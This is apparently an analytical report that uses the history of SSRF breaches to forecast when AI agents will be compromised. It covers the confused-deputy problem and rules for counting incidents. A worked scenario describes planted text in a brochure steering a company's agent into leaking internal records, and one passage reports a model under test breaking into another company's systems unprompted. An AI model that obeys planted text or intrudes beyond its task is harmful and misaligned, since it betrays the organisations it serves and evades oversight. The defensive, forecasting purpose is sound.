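# Server-Side Request Forgery Breaches as a Forecast of Infrastructure Compromise through AI Agents

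## What server-side request forgery is and why AI agents resemble it

Server-side request forgery (SSRF) is a flaw in web software that lets an outsider choose where a server sends its own requests, including to places that only the server can reach. The earliest reference in MITRE's *CWE-918*, the SSRF entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, dates from 2008. The flaw became much more damaging once companies moved their machines to cloud providers, where a forged request could bring back working credentials. AI agents, in which a language model decides which requests to send, share much of this structure but have a much shorter history. SSRF has breaches with known dates, a well-known defence and figures on how quickly customers adopted that defence, so its history may offer clues about how fast attackers will exploit agents.

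### A server that fetches on request

Many web applications have their servers fetch content from addresses that users supply. For example, a chat application may show a preview when someone pastes a link, or a site may import a picture when a user gives it the address.

MDN's *Server Side Request Forgery (SSRF)*, a page in a widely used reference for web developers, gives the example of an image-fetching service whose server can also reach the company's intranet. If the service does not check the addresses it receives, an outsider can supply an internal one. The firewall would block a request from the outsider's own computer, but the server is already inside, so it can fetch the page and return it as if it were a picture. The attack therefore works even on applications behind a firewall or a private network, as *A10:2021* (2021) from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on web security,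 points out. MDN adds that even when the server returns nothing, an outsider may learn something from the error code or from how long the request took.

The obvious fix is to check the address before fetching it. This works well for an application that needs only a handful of destinations, because the developer can list them and refuse everything else. An application that has to fetch from anywhere has no such list, and an agent that reads the open web is a clear example. Developers of these applications fall back on a list of forbidden destinations. MITRE rates that approach as moderately effective, noting that attackers can often get around it but that it may still be the strongest option available. OWASP tells developers not to use it at all.

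SSRF has never been among the most common flaws. In the data behind its 2021 list of the ten most serious web risks, OWASP found an incidence rate of 2.72 percent, which it called relatively low. It gave SSRF a category of its own anyway, because practitioners had voted it the top concern in a survey, and it observed that cloud services were making the flaw more severe. (The category did not last. The 2025 list folds SSRF into the larger heading of broken access control, as reported in SecurityWeek's *Two New Web Application Risk Categories Added to OWASP Top 10* (2025).)

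### What the cloud added

The harm a forged request can do depends on what the server can reach. A cloud machine has usually been able to reach a metadata service, an address inside the machine that gives the software on it configuration data and, often, temporary credentials. On Amazon Web Services (AWS), a customer can give a machine a role, which is a set of permissions such as reading a particular store of files. Any program on the machine can then get short-lived credentials for that role from the metadata service.

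This was an improvement on the earlier practice of copying long-lived keys into code, where they tended to leak. But the original service could not distinguish between callers. AWS's *Use instance metadata to manage your EC2 instance*, a page of its user guide, warns that no authentication protects the data and that potentially any software on the machine can view it. The only protection was that the address could be called only from the machine itself.

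SSRF defeats that protection because the forged request comes from the machine itself. The metadata service answers it, and the vulnerable application passes the credentials to the outsider. The outsider can then use them directly with the cloud provider, without exploiting the flaw again, and has whatever permissions the customer gave the machine. Datadog's *State of AWS Security* (2022), a monitoring company's survey of its own customers, describes this technique and cites the breach at the bank Capital One as one of several prominent cases.

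In November 2019 AWS released a second version of the service, IMDSv2, which requires a token to read the metadata. A program must first open a session by sending a different type of request from the one that fetches a page. It receives a secret token, which it must include in every later request. Legitimate software does this easily, but a typical SSRF flaw lets the outsider control little besides the address, so the outsider can't open a session or carry a token from one request to the next. According to AWS's *Use the Instance Metadata Service to access instance metadata*, the token also expires after six hours at most and works only on the machine that issued it.

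AWS announced IMDSv2 in *Add defense in depth against open firewalls, reverse proxies, and SSRF vulnerabilities*, reporting that its analysis of real flaws showed protection against the "vast majority" of them. AWS was describing its own product and gave no number, but the wording was careful, because the same analysis had found many SSRF flaws that let the attacker control more than the address. *Credential Dumping*, an entry in the documentation of the security company Horizon3.ai, goes further and describes IMDSv2 as not vulnerable to SSRF. AWS's weaker claim seems safer to believe.

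The Horizon3.ai entry is more reliable on the other limit. An attacker who already runs code on the machine can open a session as any legitimate program does, so the token is no obstacle. Token gating therefore addresses only intruders who go through an SSRF flaw. AWS's *Unsecured Credentials*, part of a catalogue of attack techniques, likewise distinguishes them from intruders who are present on the machine and can query the metadata service directly.

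The new version also offers no protection while the old one stays enabled. AWS left both versions available by default at launch and called the old one "fully secure". Nearly three years later, 93 percent of the machines in Datadog's sample still accepted requests without a token.

### Agents, tool servers and prompt injection

A tool-using agent is an AI model that acts by calling tools, such as web requests, databases, code execution and cloud interfaces. The model only produces text. Software around it detects any tool call in this text, runs the tool, and adds the result to the model's input so that the model can continue. A single task may take many rounds.

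The tools often come from a separate program called a tool server. Many tool servers use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that spares developers from writing a new connector for every pairing of agent and application. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) put monthly downloads of the protocol's development kits at over 400 million, four times the level at the start of the year. (Automated builds download such kits too, so this is a better measure of developers' activity than of running agents.)

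A tool server often sits inside a company's network and holds its own credentials. *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (Syed, 2026), an expired individual draft for the internet standards body IETF, describes two trust assumptions in this arrangement. The application that hosts the agent relies on the server to keep each tool within its proper scope, and the server relies on the application to send only calls with vetted inputs. Syed considers both assumptions frequently false in practice. The second can fail because the inputs come from the model, whose output depends on whatever it has just read.

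Prompt injection exploits that dependence by planting text in material an agent reads to change what the agent does. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a language model to score CVs. A candidate hides a sentence in the CV instructing the model to approve it, and the model may comply. David C attributes this to how the models work. A database engine distinguishes commands from stored data, and programmers brought SQL injection, an older attack that passes off data as commands, under control by enforcing that distinction. A language model only predicts what comes next in a sequence of text. Developers can mark outside material as data or train the model to give their own instructions priority, and both measures lower the odds of a successful attack. David C thinks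 there is a good chance that no fix for prompt injection will ever work as well as the one for SQL injection.

If the model can only write text, a successful injection produces a bad summary or a wrongly favoured candidate. If the model has tools, David C argues, designers should assume the worst that an attacker could do with direct access to them.

### One service, built twice

Suppose an insurance company runs a service that summarises documents. A user submits a web address, and the service fetches the document and returns a summary. The service runs inside the company's network because staff use it on internal reports as well as public pages. Customers can also reach it through the company's website.

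The first version of the service is a program that picks out key sentences by fixed rules. An outsider carries out a standard SSRF attack by submitting the address of an internal claims report. The program fetches the report, as it would for an employee, and returns a summary of a document the outsider had no right to see. The company's developers respond by checking each submitted address and rejecting internal ones from outsiders.

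The company then rebuilds the service as an agent with tools for fetching pages, searching internal files and sending messages. An employee asks for a summary of a supplier's brochure. The brochure is public, so its address passes the check. But someone has planted text in it that steers the model towards the claims report. The agent, which has every permission it needs, looks up the report and messages what it finds to someone outside the company.

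In both versions, an outsider without access supplies input, and a program with access acts on it. A developer can test an address against a rule because it is a short string, but a brochure is prose, and no comparable rule separates harmless prose from harmful prose. An attacker had to use the first version to exploit it, but could attack the second by writing a document that an honest employee would later want summarised. The second version also exposes every tool the agent holds, not just the ability to fetch, which is one of several reasons to be careful about how far to take the comparison.

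An agent's tools can also contain an ordinary SSRF flaw. This can happen when a tool server fetches whatever address the model supplies, and Syed points to public reports of the flaw in servers that fetch web pages and servers that drive a browser. MITRE now marks SSRF as often prevalent in AI and machine-learning products. One of its examples is a language-model framework in which an attacker could use prompt injection to carry out SSRF, making the service retrieve data from any address. The Coalition for Secure AI (2026), an industry group, sorts the threats to MCP systems into traditional ones that AI amplifies and new ones, and the rebuilt summariser could easily be vulnerable to both at once.

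Other agents have a tool that runs code on the company's machine. Whoever steers such an agent is much closer to an intruder on that machine, a case token gating never covered, than to the sender of a forged request.

### The confused deputy

In computer science, a confused deputy is a program with legitimate authority that is tricked into using it for someone who lacks it. The term comes from Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), a short paper about an incident roughly a decade earlier at Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers.

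Tymshare had a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a machine can run. Users could name a file for its debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in its own directory, so the staff had given it permission to write there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. One user named the billing file as the destination for debugging output. The operating system allowed this because the compiler had permission to write in that directory, and the output overwrote the billing records.

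Hardy could not find a faulty line of code. The compiler was correct when its programmers wrote it and became dangerous only when someone granted it an extra permission. He concluded that the compiler drew authority from two sources, the user and the directory licence, and had no way to specify which one to use for a given file. The summarising service has the same problem. It draws authority from both its place inside the network and the user's request, and when it fetches an address, it uses its network authority to satisfy the request.

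The obvious patches failed at Tymshare. The compiler could refuse to write to the billing file, but there were other sensitive files, and somebody would have to update the compiler whenever a new one appeared. Web developers later ran into the same problem with lists of forbidden addresses. Hardy preferred to have the user pass the compiler a token, which he called a capability, that both identifies a file and carries the user's own right to write to it. A user with no right to the billing file would have no such token to pass.

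Security specialists classify SSRF and prompt injection as related problems. MITRE lists SSRF under a broader weakness called "Unintended Proxy or Intermediary". David C, writing about prompt injection, calls the language model an "inherently confusable deputy" and links to the same MITRE entry to explain the term. He argues that developers can fix an ordinary confused deputy but can only reduce the risk with a language model, because the confusion is part of how it works.

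That seems right about the model but less clearly right about the system around it. Hardy proposed changing what authority the compiler received, rather than making the compiler cleverer. David C similarly recommends fixed safeguards outside the model, and quotes with approval a rule that a model handling material from some party should have only that party's privileges. At the insurance company, this rule would cut off the agent's access to internal files whenever it opened a supplier's brochure. That would prevent the leak, but it would also prevent much of the work for which a company buys an agent, such as comparing the brochure with its own records, which is a reason to doubt that companies will adopt such a rule quickly.

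David C closes with the precedent of SQL injection. Programmers learned of it in the 1990s, attacks peaked around 2010, and better defaults came only after a decade of compromises. He fears a similar wave as companies build language models into most of their applications. A reference-class forecast makes this kind of argument systematic by taking its starting estimate from a set of past cases, then adjusting for what is different about the new one. For agents, the SSRF record can provide starting estimates of how long attackers take to exploit a weakness once it is public, and how long customers take to switch on an existing defence.

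## Deciding what counts and when the clock starts

A reference-class forecast begins by counting past cases, and people who count AI security incidents arrive at very different totals. One public index, *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*, has more than 7,000 entries. OWASP (2026) drew on thousands of real-world incidents for the latest edition of its ten main risks for language-model applications. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026), which gathered the views of 23 experts, finds relatively few documented operational incidents. These findings can all be true, because the sources may count different things. The index, for instance, has a column for the catalogue numbers of software flaws, and a flaw gets one whether or not anyone has attacked it.

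### Three kinds of event

The planted brochure at the insurance company is an example of agent-mediated compromise, in which an outsider steers an organisation's own agent or tool server and so reaches its internal systems or credentials. This is the event to forecast, and news reports tend to mix it with two others.

One is AI-assisted hacking, in which attackers run their own AI agents and the victim may not use AI at all. *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026) tracks campaigns in which attackers used agents and standard hacking tools to automate intrusions.

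The other is self-directed intrusion, in which an agent breaks into a system that nobody told it to attack. The clearest example is the July 2026 intrusion at the AI company Hugging Face. According to SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, it first looked like the work of an outsider's agent, but five days later OpenAI attributed it to its own models, then under test.

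Two questions usually settle which kind an event is: whose agent did the work, and who chose the target? In an agent-mediated compromise the agent is the victim's and the outsider chooses. In AI-assisted hacking both answers are the attacker. In a self-directed intrusion no person chose the target at all. (An employee who uses the company's agent to steal from it is an insider thief and belongs in none of the three.)

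The defences differ too. The insurer can protect itself against planted text by restricting what its agent may do after reading outside material. Those restrictions won't stop a criminal whose agent finds an unpatched server, so the insurer also needs faster patching. Whoever runs the agent is best placed to prevent a self-directed intrusion, and they may work for a different company. If a forecaster counted all three kinds of incident together, a surge in criminals' use of AI would look like evidence that companies' own agents were failing.

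Some events involve both an attacker's AI and a compromised agent. For example, a criminal's agent could write the planted brochure. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026), a review that identified 284 distinct attacks in 98 sources, sensibly gives each attack one primary class, based on its decisive mechanism, and records everything else separately. Under that rule, because the insurer's agent was the way in, the event is an agent-mediated compromise, with a note that the attacker also used AI.

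### Where published taxonomies agree

The closest match comes from the AI Incident Database, a public archive of harms involving AI. Its *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) suggests that editors look at incidents as security, misuse or failure. Security covers attackers exploiting an AI system, such as by manipulating a support chatbot into handing over control of an account. Misuse covers people deliberately using AI to cause harm. Failure fits self-directed intrusion much more loosely, since it also includes a legal drafting tool that invents precedents. The guide allows the three to overlap, but a count must place each event in a single category.

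Pustozerova and colleagues make part of the same distinction. Their proposals for incident reports concern attacks on agents, and they treat incidents caused by the AI separately, citing recent ones at OpenAI and Anthropic.

*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) sorts risks by type. The list starts with goal hijack, tool misuse, and identity and privilege abuse, all of which can occur in an agent-mediated compromise, and ends with rogue agents, which is close to self-directed intrusion. AI-assisted hacking has no entry of its own, presumably because the list is for people who build and run agents. The categories can't be used to count compromises because they also cover incidents with no outside attacker. For example, tool misuse can result from an ambiguous prompt, according to TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*.

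MITRE divides the subject more clearly between two catalogues. ATLAS covers adversaries who target AI systems, as *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) explains. The older ATT&CK covers attackers' methods in general, so AI-assisted hacking belongs there, and MITRE ATT&CK's *Updates* (2026) include an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government systems among its new campaigns. According to SC Media's *AI-driven attacks target governments, cloud agents, supply chains*, the attackers used Claude and ChatGPT to automate reconnaissance and exploit development, and the breach is also among the most prominent cases in an OWASP report on generative-AI incidents. That report is therefore not a list of compromised agents. An earlier OWASP round-up (2025) explicitly included both kinds of incident, covering exploits "involving or targeting" generative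 AI.

### Milestones for attacks and defences

"Exploited" and "adopted" each cover several stages that may be years apart. The milestones below apply to both SSRF and agents.

| Milestone | Test |
|---|---|
| Public description | Someone publishes an account of how the weakness works |
| First documented malicious use | Reliable evidence shows an attacker trying it on a system without the owner's permission |
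| First breach with material harm | A named organisation loses private data, money or control of a system, and the organisation, a regulator or a court confirms it |
| Repeated exploitation | Ten unrelated organisations suffer such breaches within twelve months |
| Defence released | Any customer can switch it on |
| Secure default | New deployments have it unless the customer turns it off |
| Half enforcement | Half of the installed base refuses the old, unprotected access |
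| Near-complete enforcement | 90 percent of the installed base refuses it |

The threshold of ten organisations is arbitrary, but any fixed number beats "many".

The test for malicious use is based on that of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, which keeps a catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* counts failed attempts as exploitation, including attacks on honeypots (decoy systems). It excludes scanning, security research and proofs of concept (code that only demonstrates an attack).

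CISA defines exploitation as running malicious code, which leaves out forged requests and sentences hidden in a brochure, so the definition has to be widened to cover any request or instruction meant to gain access. CISA's catalogue is also a poor place to look for agent attacks, because an entry needs a catalogue number and a clear remedy, such as a vendor's update. A company's home-made agent may have no number, and if David C is right about prompt injection, a clean remedy may never exist. Absence from the catalogue is therefore weak evidence that nobody is attacking agents.

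MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) introduced a scale that fits between the first two milestones, with three grades of evidence for each attack technique. A technique is "feasible" if it has worked in research, "demonstrated" if it has worked in an exercise or on a realistic system, and "realized" if a real attacker has used it in an incident. Only "realized" reaches the milestone of malicious use. One incident is enough for that grade, so the scale cannot show whether exploitation has become common.

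The AI Incident Database sets a lower threshold for harm than a forecast of breaches needs. Atherton and McGregor count an unjustified account suspension or short-lived damage to someone's reputation as material harm. That makes sense for an archive, but the SSRF cases worth comparing involve stolen data.

The defence milestones are easier to state, though only enforcement is a useful measure of safety. Few machines in Datadog's survey enforced IMDSv2 years after its release, so the release date alone would have wrongly suggested that the problem was solved. A milestone also needs to specify whether it counts machines or customers, because half of all machines could enforce IMDSv2 and belong to a few large customers while most customers have changed nothing.

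### Starting the clock

The exploitation lag is eleven years if it runs from 2008, the date of MITRE's earliest reference for SSRF, to the Capital One breach in 2019. But a forged request could not have returned a cloud machine's role credentials until 2012, when Amazon introduced roles for its machines. Counting from 2012 gives seven years. The other four years passed before those credentials existed, so they are weak evidence of how fast attackers moved.

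The choice of starting date is even wider for agents. Suppose an agent-mediated breach had taken place in January 2026. The lag would be 38 years if counted from Hardy's 1988 description of the confused deputy, and about three years if counted from a 2023 paper by Greshake and others on attacks of this kind, which Pustozerova and colleagues cite. If the agent's maker had published a notice about a flaw in that product at the start of the month, counting from the notice might give a lag of two weeks.

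Most of the difference between the eleven years and the two weeks comes from comparing a whole class of weakness with a single flaw, so it doesn't show that attackers have sped up enormously. Classes and single flaws need separate series. For a class, the clock should start once someone has publicly described the mechanism and organisations are running systems on which it would work, whichever comes later. For a single flaw, it should start with the first public notice. If attackers exploit a weakness before its clock starts, the lag is negative and should stay in the data. Weaknesses that nobody has yet exploited should stay in too, with a lag of "at least" their present age, because dropping them makes attackers look faster than they are.

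The other end of the interval can also move. Atherton and McGregor date an incident by the harmful event, and use the date of a lawsuit or first news report only when nobody can establish when the event happened. This is a good default, but planted text complicates it because, as Truong-Le and colleagues point out, an attacker may insert malicious content long before an agent acts on it. Planting the content is already an attempt, so it sets the date of first malicious use, while the breach dates from the day the agent acted.

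Often nobody will know either date. EU law requires operators to keep the relevant logs for at least six months, and Pustozerova and colleagues warn that this period may expire before anyone recognises a gradual compromise. Documented lags will therefore tend to be too long.

### Three borderline cases

Suppose a manufacturer sets up a tool server so that its agent can look up stock levels. Someone leaves the server open to the internet without a password, and an outsider connects directly and copies the customer database without any model running. Atherton and McGregor ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system, and they exclude data that leaked from an AI programme through conventional access failures. By that standard this is probably not an AI incident. It does count as an agent-mediated compromise, because the outsider used the authority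 of a program that the company installed for its agent. A password would have stopped this breach but would not stop an attack that uses planted text, so a forecaster should publish the total with and without cases like this one.

In the second case, a retailer connects a sales chatbot to its customer records, and the chatbot's supplier stores the access tokens. A thief breaks into the supplier with a stolen employee password, takes the tokens and reads the records. This case does not count, although headlines would probably mention AI, because the chatbot played no part in the theft and the same method would have worked against a calendar or mailing-list service. It would count if the thief had got the tokens by steering the chatbot into revealing them. The same rule applies to SSRF, where a case counts because of how the outsider obtained the credentials, even if every later step was an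 ordinary login.

The third case is a researcher's demonstration. She plants text in an email to her own test account, shows that an AI office assistant sends private files to an outside address, and tells the maker, which fixes the flaw before she publishes. This counts only as a public description. CISA and the AI Incident Database both exclude proofs of concept, and one of the database's coding forms has a separate question for tests in controlled conditions. If she had done this to a stranger's account without permission, it would count as malicious use, whatever her motives.

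Public trackers do not always separate demonstrations from real attacks. *ASI Agentic Exploits & Incidents*, which OWASP's agent-security volunteers maintain, describes an email that could make Microsoft's Copilot leak confidential data. A proposed update would list an attacker's theft of about $106,000 from a trading agent near that entry. Of the two, only the theft is evidence of what attackers do.

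Repeated reports of one event also need a rule. Atherton and McGregor attach later articles, lawsuits and official notices to the original record. They allow a coordinated campaign to count as one incident, with separate records for independently documented victims. A campaign supplies one date for measuring exploitation lags, while repeated exploitation is measured by the number of victims, however few attackers were responsible.

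### When two people resolve the same question

Two analysts using only the three invented cases could give different answers to the question "Did attackers exploit AI agents in 2026?" One might count all three because each involves AI. The other might require that a real attacker fooled a real model, and count none. The wording allows both counts, but under the rules above only the open tool server qualifies, so the answer is one.

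Trained coders disagree too. In *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024), which proposes a taxonomy for AI security incidents, three of the authors tagged the same five incidents. Their agreement averaged 0.71 on the Jaccard index, which divides the number of labels that coders share by the number of different labels they used. They disagreed most about harm, which separates an attempted attack from a material breach.

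Percentage agreement can hide disagreement between analysts when the event is rare. Cohen's kappa corrects for this with the formula (P<sub>o</sub> − P<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − P<sub>e</sub>), where P<sub>o</sub> is the observed agreement and P<sub>e</sub> is the agreement expected by chance. If two analysts each mark one report in ten as an agent-mediated compromise, they would be expected to agree on 82 percent of reports by chance, so agreement on 91 percent gives a kappa of only 0.5. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) had two people label how organisations responded to AI incidents, and their kappa was 0.76 overall but only 0.17 on one category. A forecaster could run the same check by having two people sort a batch of old reports separately, then rewriting any rule they apply differently.

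*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) provides a template that removes much of the vagueness beforehand. It covers who is at risk, what exposes them, which event to count, and over what period. A version for agents might be "Among organisations whose agents or tool servers can reach internal systems, how many suffer an agent-mediated compromise per calendar year?"

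The event definition has to specify the unit being counted. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and found 12 matching entries for 2025. Some entries described many cases, so the estimated number of harms ranged from 10,014 to 110,025.

The exposure slot is needed because the count of breaches can rise for several reasons. More organisations may be running agents, journalists may be reporting more of the breaches, or each agent may have become more likely to suffer one. Only the last would mean that agents were getting more dangerous to run, and separating it from the others requires an estimate of how many organisations run such agents.

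## Building the dated record of SSRF breaches

The SSRF record starts with five episodes between 2019 and 2025. They vary greatly in size and in how much outsiders know about them.

| Attacks seen from | Targets | Known scale | What the forged request gave the attacker | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2019 | Capital One and other customers of Amazon's cloud | About 106 million people at the bank; at least 30 organisations lost data | Cloud credentials | An outsider emailed the bank |
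| January 2021 | Organisations running their own Microsoft Exchange mail servers | At least 30,000 organisations in the US | The mail server's own identity | Security firms spotted attacks on their clients |
| June 2021 | Websites on Amazon's cloud running a database tool, Adminer | At least one victim | Cloud credentials | Mandiant investigated an intrusion |
| January 2024 | Remote-access gateways made by Ivanti | No agreed count | A way past the login | Ivanti disclosed it |
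| March 2025 | Websites on Amazon's cloud | Attempts only | Nothing, as far as anyone has reported | F5's sensors recorded the requests |

The Capital One breach gets the most space below because a jury heard the evidence and because the bank, the prosecutors and an appeals court have all published accounts that can be checked against each other.

### A firewall with too many permissions

Paige Thompson, a former Amazon systems engineer, began breaking into the accounts of Amazon's cloud customers more than two years after she left the company, according to the Ninth Circuit's 2025 ruling on her sentence, *United States of America v. Paige A. Thompson*. She used a program to scan millions of public addresses for vulnerable machines. When she found one, she got it to return its credentials and then logged in as the customer. By the court's count, she collected credentials from at least 200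 organisations and stole data from at least 30. She also created new machines in some victims' accounts and mined cryptocurrency on them at the victims' expense.

Capital One had misconfigured its web application firewall, a program that filters out hostile requests before they reach a website, and the firewall relayed Thompson's requests to the metadata service. Krebs on Security's *What We Can Learn from the Capital One Hack* (2019), which drew on a source with direct knowledge of the investigation, identified this as SSRF. It also reported that the firewall's role had far more access than a firewall needs, since it could list and read the files in any of the bank's storage folders. Hardy's compiler at Tymshare also became dangerous because of an extra permission.

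The forged request therefore contributed the credentials, and the role decided how much those credentials were worth. With a narrower role, Thompson would have had the same flaw to exploit and much less to steal. (Amazon blamed the misconfigured firewall and denied that its metadata service had caused the breach in any way.)

Capital One (2019) encrypted its data as standard, but acknowledged that the way the intruder got in also allowed her to decrypt it. For the most sensitive fields, such as Social Security numbers, the bank usually stored a generated substitute and kept the means of reversing the substitution elsewhere. As a result, a theft affecting about 100 million people in the United States and 6 million in Canada exposed only about 140,000 US Social Security numbers and 80,000 bank account numbers, though it also exposed about a million Canadian Social Insurance Numbers. Most of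 the stolen records were credit card applications, some dating back to 2005.

These figures varied by source and over time. On the day the bank announced them, an FBI agent swore to lower ones, about 120,000 Social Security numbers and 77,000 account numbers, in the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Complaint for Violation of 18 U.S.C. § 1030(a)(2)* (2019). The appeals court later put the number of Americans affected at 98 million. In early 2021 the bank was still finding people it had missed. A notice among the Maine Attorney General's Office's *Data Breach Notifications* adds 20 residents of that state whose Social Security numbers were in the stolen data, for a new total of 1,233. These differences don't change the picture of the breach, but a count published in the first week is provisional, even when the victim has every reason to get it right.

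### Four months unnoticed

The bank's logs date the intrusion to the day. On March 12, 2019, an IP address belonging to an anonymising service tried to reach the bank's data. On March 22 someone used the firewall's credentials to list the bank's storage folders and copy files from them, and the bank dates the theft to that day and the next. On April 21 the intruder listed the folders again. A file with the same timestamp, naming more than 700 of the folders, then appeared on the code-sharing site GitHub at a web address that included Thompson's full name.

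The bank confirmed the theft on July 19, which was 119 days after the copying began. A stranger had alerted it on July 17 by emailing its address for reports from security researchers to say that some of its data appeared to have leaked.

Accounts of that tip differ slightly. In the bank's announcement, an outside researcher reported a "configuration vulnerability", which sounds like a routine bug report. The email reproduced in the complaint is about leaked data. In *United States v. Paige Thompson*, the Department of Justice's public summary of the case, the tipster is a GitHub user who had seen Thompson's post. The appeals court's account starts earlier, in June, when Thompson sent a security professional unsolicited private messages about the theft, with links to the data and threats to distribute it. The professional reported the breach to the bank. These accounts may well describe the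 same person at different points, and in all of them the bank learned of the theft because Thompson had talked about it.

That is worrying for anyone using the public record to measure how often this happens. The evidence was in the logs throughout. The firewall's account does not normally list storage folders, and the requests to do so came through Tor, a network that hides where a connection starts. A large bank with a well-funded security team still missed it for four months. A smaller company would probably have done no better, and most thieves don't post the evidence under their own names.

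### One victim, then thirty, then two hundred

The first complaint charged Thompson over Capital One alone, so an analyst counting victims in August 2019 would have recorded one, although the FBI agent suspected from her chat messages that there were other intrusions. Two years later, the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Superseding Indictment* (2021) put the number of organisations that had lost data at more than 30. It describes seven without naming them, including a state agency, a public research university, a foreign telecommunications group and a company that sells protection against data theft. The 2025 ruling gives the figure of at least 200 organisations that lost credentials.

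A jury in Seattle convicted Thompson on June 17, 2022. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Former Seattle tech worker convicted of wire fraud and computer intrusions* lists one count of wire fraud, five of unauthorised access to a protected computer and one of damaging a protected computer. The jury acquitted her of access device fraud and aggravated identity theft. (The bank, for its part, paid an $80 million fine.)

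The federal guidelines gave a range of 168 to 210 months in prison for Thompson, and prosecutors asked for 84 months. Judge Robert Lasnik sentenced her to the roughly 100 days she had already spent in custody, plus five years of probation, three of them in home detention. In March 2025 the Ninth Circuit vacated the sentence by two votes to one. The majority held that Lasnik had given too much weight to Thompson's personal history and had been clearly wrong to find that she had not acted maliciously. The dissenting judge considered the sentence reasonable under the deferential standard that appeals courts apply. Lasnik then imposed time served and home confinement again and kept the order to repay $40.7 million, according to CyberScoop's *Court reimposes original sentence for Capital One hacker*. At the first hearing, he had agreed that a 100-day sentence might lead other people to take the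 chance. The public record does not show whether anyone did, but the case gives little reason to expect that punishment deterred later attackers.

The indictment also helps to date the SSRF milestones set out earlier. It gives dates for six victims, starting with the data-protection company on March 5, 2019 and ending with the telecommunications group on April 5. The earliest documented malicious use of this route to cloud credentials therefore came about two and a half weeks before the theft from Capital One. Repeated exploitation, defined as ten organisations within twelve months, followed almost at once. Counting that milestone as met relaxes the rules slightly, because they require named victims and the indictment names only one. But an appeals court has stated the total as fact, which seems good enough.

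One person with a scanning program did all of this. With SSRF in the cloud, there was hardly any time between the first breach and the tenth, though a forecaster might have expected an interval in which other attackers copied the idea and defenders had time to react. The program that found the first victim also found the others, and Capital One did not learn of its own loss until July.

### The Exchange attacks of 2021

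The episode in the table with the most victims was a series of attacks on Exchange, Microsoft's mail server software, which did not involve metadata services. On March 2, 2021, Microsoft (2021) disclosed that attackers were using four previously unknown flaws in Exchange against organisations that ran it on their own machines. It attributed the attacks with high confidence to Hafnium, a group it believes works for the Chinese state.

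One of the four flaws, an SSRF, let an outsider send arbitrary requests and authenticate as the Exchange server. Two others let an intruder write files anywhere on the server, but only after logging in. The last let an intruder run code with the highest privileges, but required administrator rights or another flaw first. The SSRF gave the attackers the initial access they needed to exploit the other flaws and take control of the server. They then copied mailboxes and installed web shells, small programs that let them return later.

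According to the timeline compiled by Krebs on Security (2021), Microsoft learned of the problem about eight weeks before it released a fix. A researcher at the security firm DEVCORE reported it on January 5. Another firm, Volexity, spotted attacks on January 6 and later found traces of them going back to January 3. Microsoft had planned to release its fix on March 9, but brought the release forward by a week after attackers moved, in the last days of February, from a few chosen targets to scanning the whole internet. By March 5, at least 30,000 organisations in the United States had a backdoor on their servers, and by March 10 the security firm ESET had counted at least ten separate espionage and criminal groups using the flaws.

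Brian Krebs, who writes the site, told a sceptical reader that estimates like the figure of 30,000 come from large network providers, each of which can see what share of the vulnerable servers on its own network show signs of compromise. Adding these up gives a reasonable but inexact total. His worldwide figure of "hundreds of thousands" looks less reliable. Microsoft put the number of Exchange servers in the world at 400,000, so even the lowest reading, 200,000, would mean that at least half of them had been compromised within days, assuming that each organisation ran only one.

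An Exchange compromise counts as an SSRF breach because the outsider got in by forging a request. However, most of the damage came from the later steps, and fixing any one of the flaws would have broken part of the chain. With Exchange included, SSRF has tens of thousands of known victims. Without it, the well-documented cases include only a few dozen victims that lost data, or a couple of hundred if stolen credentials count. There is no correct choice, so a forecaster should publish both totals. The total without Exchange is probably more useful for comparison with agents, because those thefts depended on authority that customers had given to a program, rather than on a series of bugs in a single product.

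### UNC2903 and the old metadata service

In June 2021, more than two years after Thompson, another attacker took credentials from Amazon's metadata service. *Old Services, New Tricks* (Schondorfer, Zaveri and colleagues, 2022) describes the attacker, a group that the security firm Mandiant calls UNC2903. The group looked for websites running outdated versions of Adminer, a tool for managing databases through a browser. Adminer had an SSRF flaw that became public in February 2021, along with code showing how to exploit it against sites on Amazon's cloud.

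The group scanned more than 2,100 addresses in late June. In the intrusion that Mandiant reconstructed, an automated scan found the vulnerable page, and 18 minutes later someone appears to have shared the link in a chat group. The attackers reached the metadata service three hours and 15 minutes after their first access and used the credentials it returned to steal data. Mandiant saw no attempt to sell the data or extort anyone, and never established the group's motive.

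Amazon had released its token-gated metadata service 19 months before this theft, which succeeded because the old service was still answering requests. Mandiant's researchers built a test machine with the same vulnerable tool and found that the attack could no longer get the credentials once they switched the machine to the new metadata service. This test is the most direct evidence in any of the five episodes that the defence would have stopped a real theft.

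Sources differ on the number of victims. Schondorfer and colleagues at Mandiant say they observed the group stealing data from "at least one victim", while TechTarget's news story credits the group with a string of successes. Mandiant's lower number is the one to use because Mandiant did the investigation. Its report also overstates somewhat, opening with "recent upticks" in the abuse of cloud services without giving a figure.

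### Gateways in 2024 and a scan in 2025

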